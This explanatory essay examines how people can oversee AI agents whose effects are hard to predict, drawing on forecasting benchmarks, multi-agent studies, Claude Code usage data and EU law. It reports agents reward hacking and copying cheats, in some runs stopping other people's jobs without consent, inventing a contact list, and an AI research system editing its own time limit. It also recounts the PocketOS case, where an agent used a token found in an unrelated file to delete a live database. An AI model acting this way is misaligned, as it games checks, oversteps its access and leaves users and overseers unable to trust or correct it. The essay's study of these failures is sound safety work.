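AI systems have also caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about politics, economics and other events. ForecastBench is a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a separate contest between its professional forecasters and AI systems. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems. That gap could easily be due to chance, and it was down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.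 Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual AI system.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disputes the ForecastBench result. It points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although they do better in teams. It also suspects that AI systems rely on the prices in prediction markets, where people bet on events. Some ForecastBench questions come with such a price, and Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including the superforecasters, had beaten the price they were given, after allowing for the number of tests. The Metaculus contest used current human forecasts, so the objection about old data doesn't apply to it, and its result supports near-parity between AI systems and people. However, near-parity doesn't show how predictable the events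 are.

Supervisors also need to predict what difference an action will make. The engineer, for example, wants to know how the outcome will differ if the agent restarts the cart service or leaves it alone. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute still thought AI systems were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and that nobody has established how well AI systems answer causal ones.

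A model that forecasts well may still predict the effects of an action badly. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) tested whether models that forecast demand well also estimate correctly what a change in price would do. Often they did not, and more data improved the estimates only when past prices had not been set in response to demand. The shop's records have the same problem, because the agent adds copies of a service when traffic is heavy, so extra copies and slow pages appear together in the logs. A model could use this pattern to forecast slow pages accurately and still be wrong about whether another copy would help.

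In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested how well 24 AI models could predict events in simulated worlds. They saved each world at one moment, gave the models a written report describing it, and asked what would happen next. They then ran most of the worlds forward 1,000 times from that moment to obtain the true probabilities. More capable models generally did better, but the results were uneven.

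In a simulated epidemic where part of the population received a vaccine, all 23 models in the comparison did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccination. Without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 beat a standard set of epidemic equations given only the same report as the models. In a strategy game, Lee and colleagues revealed a fact about the future and let the models revise their forecasts. When the fact mattered, the models revised in the right direction in 86 to 94 per cent of cases, but they misjudged the size of the change so badly that, on average, the revised forecasts were no better than the first ones. An earlier paper on the same method, *ForecastBench-Sim: A Simulated-World Forecasting Benchmark* (2026), describes a pilot in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, forecast much worse after learning of a real intervention in the game. Giving it a meaningless condition instead made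 almost no difference.

Lee and colleagues ran most models at their lowest reasoning settings, and a written report gives less information than the full state of the simulation. Models with more time and better access to the system would probably do better. AI forecasting has made some complex situations, such as large-scale weather over the next nine days, merely complicated. It has not yet done so for the effects of an intervention, which the engineer who has to approve a restart needs to predict.

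### The outcome, the spread and the worst case

"Predicting what an action will cause" can mean predicting the exact outcome, predicting the possible outcomes and their probabilities, or finding a limit on how bad the outcome can be.

Suppose the shop's agent proposes to send out a code that takes £5 off an order. Nobody can predict exactly how many people will use it, because customers may share it with friends or post it on a forum. From earlier campaigns, the shop might estimate a 90% chance that between 300 and 900 people will use it. If the shop limits the code to 1,000 uses, the discount can cost at most £5,000, whatever customers do.

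Average outcomes can be predictable even when individual outcomes aren't. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier model of Twitter that explained only about a third of the variation in how far individual posts spread (R² of 0.34), but its average predictions matched the average results almost perfectly (0.98). A manager who approves thousands of similar actions can rely on such averages, but an engineer who approves one restart during an outage gets a single outcome, which may be far from the average.

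Rare, bad outcomes matter most to a supervisor, and AI models estimate them poorly. In a city simulation, Lee and colleagues asked models about events whose true probability averaged 1.5 per cent. The models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 per cent, and an engineer who believed them would block many harmless actions. Models can also underestimate quantities. If their 75th percentile estimates were accurate, a quarter of outcomes would exceed them. In the strategy game, 55.8 per cent did at the longest horizon, and in forecasts of historical measles outbreaks 20 weeks ahead, 82.3 per cent did.

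More capable models don't always predict better. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave models the rising part of simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health intervention reversed them. The more capable models predicted the range of outcomes less accurately because their upper estimates extended the growth too far. When growth was linear and then broke off, the more capable models did better. The same problem with exponential growth appeared in data on COVID-19, house prices, hyperinflation and measles. In one forecast for Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but it still followed the trend and gave middle estimates about seven million times too high. Forecasts can be too low in most measles outbreaks and still lose most of their accuracy to a few enormous overestimates, so the two studies'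 measles results could both be right even though they seem to conflict. An overload driven by repeated requests could grow and break off in the same way as the epidemics, so the engineer should be wary of an agent's estimate of how bad it will get.

A bound doesn't require an estimate of what customers will do. The £5,000 limit holds as long as the counter works and nobody can get around it, but it covers only the cost of the discount. If ten thousand people arrive to try the code, their traffic may bring down checkout and cost the shop far more. Tight coupling makes bounds hard to set because an action whose direct effects are strictly limited can still do damage through parts of the system that nobody considered.

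People in complex situations learn the exact effects of their actions only afterwards, but in many cases they can estimate the range of likely effects beforehand. Even in a chaotic situation, they can sometimes set a limit on the effects. The engineer has to predict one particular outcome to decide whether to approve a return to an old version, but the rule that stops the agent from deleting the whole installation works even if nobody knows why checkout is failing.

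## Unpredictability that comes from the agents themselves

An agent can make the outcome of an easy task hard to predict. The shop's overload would be a complex task for anyone. The familiar memory crash is a clear task, but its outcome becomes uncertain if the agent usually restarts the payment service but occasionally rewrites the service's configuration. Two agents that each behave well alone can also cause trouble together. For example, if one adds copies of a service when pages are slow and another removes idle copies to save money, they could repeatedly undo each other's work.

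The engineer can prepare for the overload by studying the traffic, and for the erratic agent by testing it repeatedly. Neither method would reveal the conflict between the two agents, which appears only when both run together.

### Coding agents and ordinary tools

The software architect Chris Richardson argued in March 2026 that working with a coding agent is itself a complex activity. In *Why GenAI-based coding agents are a complex domain in Cynefin*, he compares agents with ordinary developer tools such as programming languages, databases and build tools, which he considers clear or complicated. These tools follow stable rules, even though systems built with them can behave in surprising ways. Developers can look up the rules, and when something breaks, they can usually find the reason through analysis.

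A coding agent doesn't follow a fixed set of rules. Its output depends on how the wording of the request, the model's settings, the tools it calls, the documents it retrieves and the existing code interact. A small change in wording, context or model version can have a disproportionate effect, so a request that works today may fail after the next update. Models also generate text by sampling from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce different results.

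Richardson concludes that companies that treat agents as merely complicated will trust their output too much and invest too little in feedback and human checks. He wants automated tests and live monitoring to replace written policy as the main means of governance. He thinks the team that supplies agents to a company's developers should spread what works and provide guardrails, without prescribing "one true way". He accepts that some good practices may settle, but expects new models and tools to keep changing them.

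### What repeated trials can tell

Richardson's case combines randomness with sensitivity to context, which have different consequences for a supervisor. Randomness alone doesn't make cause and effect unknowable, because averages can be predictable even when single outcomes aren't. The engineer can repeat the memory crash many times in a copy of the shop and count how often the agent does something other than restart the service.

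The rarer the failure the engineer worries about, the more trials the engineer needs. If an agent fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. To be 95 per cent confident that the agent fails less than once in a thousand restarts, the engineer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Thirty trials without a failure rule out, with the same confidence, only failure rates above roughly 10 per cent.

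Sensitivity is the harder problem, because a failure rate measured in a trial holds only for the conditions of that trial. A new model version, a longer history of alerts or a note left by another agent could change it. Switching off random sampling wouldn't help much, because the agent rarely gets exactly the same input twice in the live shop. An agent may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

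*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how strongly context affects agents and how regular its effects are. The 17 experiments used programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and report any task they couldn't complete. Some agents cheated by writing code that passed the faulty test anyway. Exploiting a flaw in the scoring like this to earn a good score is called reward hacking.

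One sentence in the instructions greatly changed how often agents cheated. Of 68 agents working alone who read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents in teams whose instructions lacked that sentence, and who had not yet seen any teammate's work, only 4 did. This is the disproportionate effect that Richardson describes, but it can be measured. Vaid could use the rates from earlier experiments to choose sample sizes for later ones and to write down a predicted range of results before each began.

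In these experiments, cause and effect were statistical. Nobody could predict whether a particular agent would cheat, but Vaid could find out what made cheating more common. By the same reasoning, the server agent is complicated rather than complex for an engineer whose trials resemble the live shop. It becomes complex when models, instructions or surroundings change faster than the engineer can repeat the trials.

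### Agents that copy a cheat

Trials of single agents can miss the most important condition, the presence of other agents. In Vaid's first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 and gave them a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

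Those agents all ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, and results for other models varied widely. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6-terra, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If those cases count as independent trials, they are still compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5 per cent. Vaid points to another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up.

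Catching the cheat only partly stopped other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, nearly always labelled "rejected", 59 cheated too. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a method. The permission explains why agents copied the same code more often when the record called it accepted, and the method explains why many copied it even after a rejection. A supervisor who marks an agent's mistake in a shared log but leaves it there for other agents to read may therefore help it spread.

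Cheating also carried over to new work. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed, with rates of 39 and 32 per cent.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. So the results show how easily cheating spreads under these conditions, but not how often it starts in companies that use teams of agents.

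### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents can also behave worse in a team without copying bad behavior. Anthropic had reported that teams of agents found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. To find out why, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

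One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of the cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them, which would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide which requirement to miss.

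The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On a different job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. Testing one agent therefore didn't show how a team of the same agents would behave, and neither did testing the team on another job.

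Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Each programmer agent kept to its own part, and teams were less likely than the single agent to run the finished program on real data, notice missed cases and try to fix them. Across the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. The difference fell to 4 points after statistical adjustment for these three behaviours.

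This analysis has weaknesses. The behaviours were judged from the transcripts by another model that already knew each run's outcome, and the same explanation fitted the news job less well. But a direct intervention also supports the explanation. Results improved most reliably when one programmer was responsible for the safety of the whole system and the manager wrote down the safety requirements at the start. Group chats and mutual reviews helped much less consistently. All the models were from the Claude family, and about 30 runs for each combination were enough to detect large gaps but not rare failures.

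### One agent for each person

In Srinivasan's teams, all the agents worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people and have to share something, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. Across 77 scenarios, it compared these teams with a single coordinator acting for everybody. Current models could handle each request on its own, so poor results in a team pointed to a failure of coordination.

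Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that shared a computing budget and could exchange messages achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64 per cent. Many agents never acted. As Claude Sonnet 5 teams grew from 4 to 16 members, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent. These runs usually scored higher, so a supervisor who looked only at the total score would not have noticed that people had lost work.

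The food orders and trip bookings failed for a different reason. One person in each group made a special request, such as eating early because of a medicine. In 94 to 99 per cent of completed runs, the request went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues then repeated the failed Opus 5 runs, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. The agent honoured the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers repeated the runs without the block.

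More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could message each other successfully booked 70 per cent of urgent patients, compared with 81 per cent for agents that shared only the calendar and patient notes. Clearer instructions to book patients the same day raised the team's success to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84 per cent. Appointing a lead agent improved the use of the computing budget but made almost no difference to the orders and bookings.

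These failures recurred often enough for the researchers to measure them and, in many cases, fix them. A supervisor who can test the whole group may find its behaviour merely complicated, even if tests of the individual agents reveal nothing wrong. But the fixes depended on the setting, so an engineer can't assume that a fix for one group of agents will work for another.

### When agents meet other organisations' agents

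Testing a whole group of agents requires access to all of them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, maps how risks change as that access disappears. It distinguishes agents that all belong to one organisation, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents that interact with unknown agents on the open internet. Each setting has the risks of the one before it, plus new ones.

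Errors can already pass from agent to agent inside one organisation, and having several agents check the same thing may not stop them. If three agents each misread one alert in ten, and their errors were independent, all three would misread the same alert one time in a thousand. But agents built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong.

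One example comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a digital workspace. An agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look the list up, that agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The agents ran on models from different companies, but that alone did not prevent the error from spreading.

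Now suppose the shop's agent asks the payment company's agent to "reset" a stalled connection. The shop uses the word to mean reopening the connection, but the payment company uses it to mean cancelling all pending payments. Each agent follows its own instructions correctly. Neither company can see the other's logs or run the other's agent in a test, so each may find nothing wrong on its own side. The shop could have reversed a bad change to its own servers, but it can't restore the payments by itself.

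On the open internet, the shop may not know who runs the other agent or whether it is hostile. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant hidden instructions for other agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A company can also end up dealing with an unknown agent by accident, when a customer sends one to a help desk designed for people.

The framework maps possible failures and controls but doesn't estimate how likely each failure is. Its evidence is a mix of incidents, simulations and hypothetical cases. In mid-2026, the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents deliberately, so the framework's longer-term scenarios may not happen in the form it describes.

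### What complexity science adds

*Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Noam Kolt, Michal Shur-Ofry and Reuven Cohen, 2025) treats these failures as part of a wider pattern. It identifies several features of complex systems in AI, including the danger of cascading failure, feedback loops, and abilities that seem to appear suddenly.

The support for these comparisons varies. Feedback loops are well documented, for example in house prices, which can respond to the programs that predict them. Cascades are well established in other networks. A power cut, for example, can disable the internet and so cause further power cuts. For AI, the paper says only that similar dynamics "could—and perhaps already do—arise". The comparison between a model's new abilities and water freezing is an analogy. Water freezes at a known temperature, but the paper offers no way to calculate when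 a model will gain a particular ability.

Kolt and colleagues derive three recommendations from these features. Regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale, adapt their rules as new information arrives, and set thresholds for action that don't require complete evidence. The main argument for acting early is a comparison with pandemics. When harm spreads exponentially, delay multiplies the damage, while the burden of precautions often grows only in proportion to their number. If a fault spread among agents and doubled every ten minutes, waiting an hour would leave 64 times as many agents affected.

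Vaid's largest experiment partly tests this comparison. It placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Where honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 per cent. In a separate experiment with small teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated despite the same kind of warning when the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did when the system had already accepted it.

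Cheating spread between neighbours, and warnings worked better before the system had endorsed cheating, much as Kolt and colleagues would expect. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Four rounds are also too few to establish exponential growth. The engineer would need to measure how fast mistakes spread among the shop's own agents, and whether those mistakes continue when the task changes, before relying on the pandemic comparison to decide when to step in.

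## Oversight that is fixed in advance

Permissions, approvals, written specifications and tests all settle something before an agent acts. They depend on different kinds of knowledge, only some of which is a forecast of what the agent's actions will cause. The case against them relies on the mistaken assumption that each one depends on such a forecast.

### What people must know beforehand

Permissions limit what an agent can reach. The agent identifies itself to another system with a credential, often a string of characters called a token, and that system carries out any request the credential allows. A sandbox is stricter and confines the agent to a part of a computer that is cut off from other files and networks. To set such limits, the supervisor has to know what each credential gives access to, what the agent needs for its task, and how much damage anyone could do with everything the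 agent can reach. The supervisor doesn't have to know which permitted actions the agent will choose.

Working out what the agent will need can take a lot of work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Many people loosen the limits instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and that many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off.

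To approve a particular command, the supervisor has to know what it will do to the system in its present state, so approval depends on prediction more than any other form of oversight does.

But people also approve obviously dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the command in an approval request with a clearly dangerous one. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands. An automatic check that looks for irreversible, destructive or outward-facing actions blocked 89 per cent of them. The testers didn't need better forecasts to recognise the danger. Approval fatigue, a separate cause of failure, probably explains much of the gap between the testers and the check. The check is also fixed in advance, because its criteria are set before the agent starts work. Anthropic sells the product that contains the check, and the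 testers might have been more careful with their own projects. In August 2026, the check replaced approval of each action as the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans, but the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A written specification states what the agent should produce or how it should work. Its writers need to know what a correct result looks like, including in unusual cases. In the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, researchers argued about how much to specify. A "minimal" prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output. A "maximal" one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. The project supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, leaving the agent to assemble what the scientists had already worked out.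 In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more to run. Outside a test, a person who spells out every important detail loses much of the benefit of delegating.

Instructions also need enforcement. Passi and Singh recall the AI Scientist, a research system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Its developers limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The developers knew what they wanted, but they had left the limit where the system could try to change it.

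Testing before deployment means running the agent on sample tasks and comparing its work with a standard. Testers need to know what conditions the agent will meet and which signs would reveal a failure. The agent that used one fly to represent a whole group passed its test because the test checked its figures but not its method. The lead researcher described a subtler risk in classifying leg movements. The programming language Python numbers list items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. Each label then describes the wrong moment, even though the code runs without errors and the plot looks plausible.

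Passi and Singh trace such failures to the gap between goal, plan and execution. They conclude that oversight is effective only when supervisors know enough about the agent's abilities and limits, see enough of its work, have meaningful control over it, and can intervene in time. Timely intervention depends on the other three conditions. The builders of the systems they observed concentrated on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

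This fieldwork shows that oversight fixed in advance can fail, but it doesn't support the idea that complexity was the cause. Analysing a fly's movements is complicated, but a biologist can say beforehand what a sound analysis involves, so the test of the group's speed could have checked the method too. Passi and Singh also studied prepared tasks in one laboratory, where a missed error does far less harm than it would in a live shop.

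### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, published an account about thirty hours later, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the environment where developers try out changes.

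The agent found a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete live data. The agent sent a single command, and within nine seconds the database was gone, apparently along with the backups, which Railway stored in the same volume. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, adds that the volume had the same name in staging and in the live system.

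The agent had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. Cursor advertised guardrails against changes that could destroy live systems. Railway's chief executive told Crane, "We have evals for this", meaning tests of such behaviour. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The shared name makes that plausible, but Passi and Singh warn that models' explanations of their own actions are often inaccurate or incomplete.

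It was easy to foresee that a program able to delete live data might one day do so, even though hardly anyone could have predicted this sequence of actions. Railway had already prepared for accidental deletions by people. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's own account, explains that a deletion ordered through Railway's website took effect only after 48 hours and could be undone until then. The same deletion ordered by a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to programs.

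Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that customers could create tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required. A token limited to staging would have protected the live database. But if Crane needed the token for the live service's domains, a token limited to the live environment might still have allowed the deletion. The 48-hour delay would have worked in either case.

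Crane spent the day after the deletion helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, starting from a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reported.

Some safeguards limit damage without anyone having to predict behaviour, which is the strongest reply to the claim that advance oversight requires knowing what actions will cause. The delay is a good example, as is the cap on the shop's discount codes. The delay would contain a deletion whether a confused agent, a faulty script or a tired engineer ordered it. It does require accurate knowledge of the system. Crane didn't know what his token gave access to, but this was a fact about Railway's software that someone could have established beforehand. Railway's documentation also stated that wiping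 a volume deletes its backups.

PocketOS was therefore harmed because nobody had set a limit whose need was foreseeable. A single well-publicised incident can't show how many failures are of this kind, and limits set in advance also leave gaps. A delay on deletion wouldn't stop an agent from sending the database to a stranger. A list of forbidden actions covers only the harms its writers have thought of. Allowing only listed actions may block the repair that an unusual outage needs, and even a permitted action can do harm indirectly, as when an ordinary restart overloads the shop's database.

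### Specifications that a computer can check

Zietsman (2026), an independent software researcher, argues that a precise specification turns a complex task into a complicated one, as well as limiting damage. Drawing on Cynefin's account of constraints, he argues that a vague request gives an agent only enabling constraints, so the agent decides unusual cases itself and the developer learns only afterwards what it decided. An executable specification, which a computer can check automatically, supplies governing constraints.

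Such a specification consists of scenarios, each with a starting condition, an action and a required result. In one of Zietsman's examples, a program splits a list of ten items into pages of five, numbered from zero, so the scenario requires page 1 to contain items 6 to 10. Any other result fails the check before a customer sees it. The developer can therefore analyse cause and effect in advance, so Zietsman places the task in the complicated domain.

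He also ran three small experiments on the related claim that AI reviewers without a specification miss errors that a specification would catch. Each experiment used five short programs, each with one planted error. AI models reviewed every program five times without a specification. Separately, a computer ran scenarios written to detect the errors, and these caught all fifteen.

In the experiment with textbook errors, such as mishandling leap years, Claude also caught every error in every review. When the programs broke the conventions of a particular trade, it caught three of the errors every time and a fourth in four reviews out of five. It never noticed that one program used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known values. In all five reviews of that program, it raised a concern about sorting and declared the program correct. In an earlier run, comments in the programs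 had stated the conventions, but Zietsman removed the comments because they were acting as specifications.

The last experiment added tools from OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Together with Claude, they caught the error in 57 of 100 reviews. None of the four caught a violation of a medical coding rule in any of the 20 reviews of one program. Another program had swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude's reviews all described the wrong figures as the official ones, while Google's Gemini caught the swap each time. On its first run, Gemini had opened the specification files on the same computer, so Zietsman repeated its reviews in a sandbox.

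Zietsman calls these results directional and not statistically significant. He planted the errors instead of sampling real ones. The scenarios also had an unfair advantage because their author knew where to look, while a developer writing a specification for real work has to think of possible errors before the agent makes them. Amazon's tool ran on an Anthropic model, so the reviewers weren't fully independent.

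The experiments also don't test the claim about Cynefin. The trade conventions already existed, and an expert could have looked them up, so writing these programs was arguably complicated rather than complex from the start. Zietsman attributes the complexity of software to what users need and how requirements will change. People have to learn about those needs before they can record them in a specification. He accepts that code may fully satisfy a specification that describes the wrong product, and he relies on user testing and observation of real use to catch such mistakes.

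He makes a similar concession about faults that depend on the running system, such as two processes that interfere only when their timing is unlucky, or errors that appear when part of a network fails. For these he recommends monitoring, testing under heavy load and similar methods. The shop's overload is one of these faults. Once the team has explained it, they can specify that no service may repeat a failed request more than three times and check every new version against that rule, which makes the same mistake easy to catch. Whether they could have written the rule before the first overload depends on what other engineers had already learned from their own overloads.

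Specifications can make parts of a complex task orderly, so a supervisor has less to discover while the agent runs. This weakens the claim that oversight fixed in advance fails in complex situations. But specifications don't help with an interaction that nobody has yet understood or thought to exclude.

### From approving actions to interrupting them

Oversight in practice is less fixed than the argument assumes. Passi and Singh found that most research on human oversight, and many of the agent systems they examined, favour checking an agent's work afterwards. Users of coding agents also change how they supervise them as they gain experience.

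Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted.

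Anthropic suggests that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The change may also partly reflect experienced users giving the agent harder tasks, or people who distrusted it giving up long before their 750th session. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and in another 17 per cent of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so not every interruption was a response to danger. The study didn't measure whether people interrupted in time to prevent harm. It also covered only one company's product, used mainly for programming, where people can test the results more easily than in most other work.

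The agent can also prompt intervention. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Such a question helps a supervisor who hasn't foreseen the ambiguity, if the agent recognises it. The PocketOS agent, by its own account, guessed when it should have asked.

Anthropic also analysed nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks, at 67 per cent of actions compared with 87 per cent on the simplest. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the figures for human involvement are upper bounds.

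On this evidence, limits set in advance are common, but experienced users also supervise agents during the run. How much people should rely on watching an agent depends partly on whether they can undo its actions. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, which suggests that a company could reserve strict approval for a small number of them. At that rate, an agent that takes a thousand actions a day would still take about eight irreversible ones, and someone would have to identify them in advance.

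Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, because such rules would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that advice, though its measurements give the advice some support.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the main European law on AI, doesn't require approval of every action either. Its Article 14 covers human oversight of systems the law classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The article probably wouldn't apply to the shop's server agent. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer doesn't remove a system from the high-risk category.

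The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must identify the necessary measures and either build them in or leave them to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override it or bring it to a halt "in a safe state". They must also stay alert to the temptation to over-rely on it.

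These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which concerns products already subject to EU safety laws.

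The wording of Article 14 leaves room for adaptive oversight, in which supervisors adjust their limits and interventions as they learn how an agent behaves. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that an overseer is someone who can intervene without taking part in every decision. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) goes further, arguing that sending every action to a human reviewer would comply with the wording of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. Baum and colleagues propose a cycle in which people repeatedly specify what they want, let the agent run, inspect the results and revise the specification. They match the features such a system needs to the abilities that Article 14 requires supervisors to have. On their reading, the deployer could have a duty to write the specification, while the provider would have to design an agent that makes the cycle possible.

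Adaptation has legal limits, however. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) considers review after the fact insufficient when an irreversible action, such as a payment or a change to a live database, would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In those cases, it calls for confirmation before high-impact actions, ways to undo them where technically feasible, and boundaries that the deployer can adjust. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the more basic objection that Article 14 assumes people can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. Where they can't, switching to adaptive oversight won't make the agent comply.

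Adaptive oversight could therefore probably satisfy Article 14, but only if the provider has prepared the means for it in advance. Even the stop button requires someone to work out, before the agent starts, at which points it can stop safely. If an engineer halts an agent halfway through moving customer records between databases, the shop may be worse off than if the agent had finished.

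## How experienced people decide under pressure

The argument's last premise is that supervisors can do some good by probing an unpredictable system, or by acting first to contain damage. An engineer who tries this during an outage has little time and has seen only part of what the agent did. The main reason to think they can succeed comes from naturalistic decision-making, a field that studies how people in other jobs decide under similar pressure. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) traces the field to a 1989 meeting of 30 researchers who studied firefighters, nuclear plant controllers, military officers and others. The year before, a US Navy cruiser had shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, and the Navy responded with a research programme on decisions under stress.

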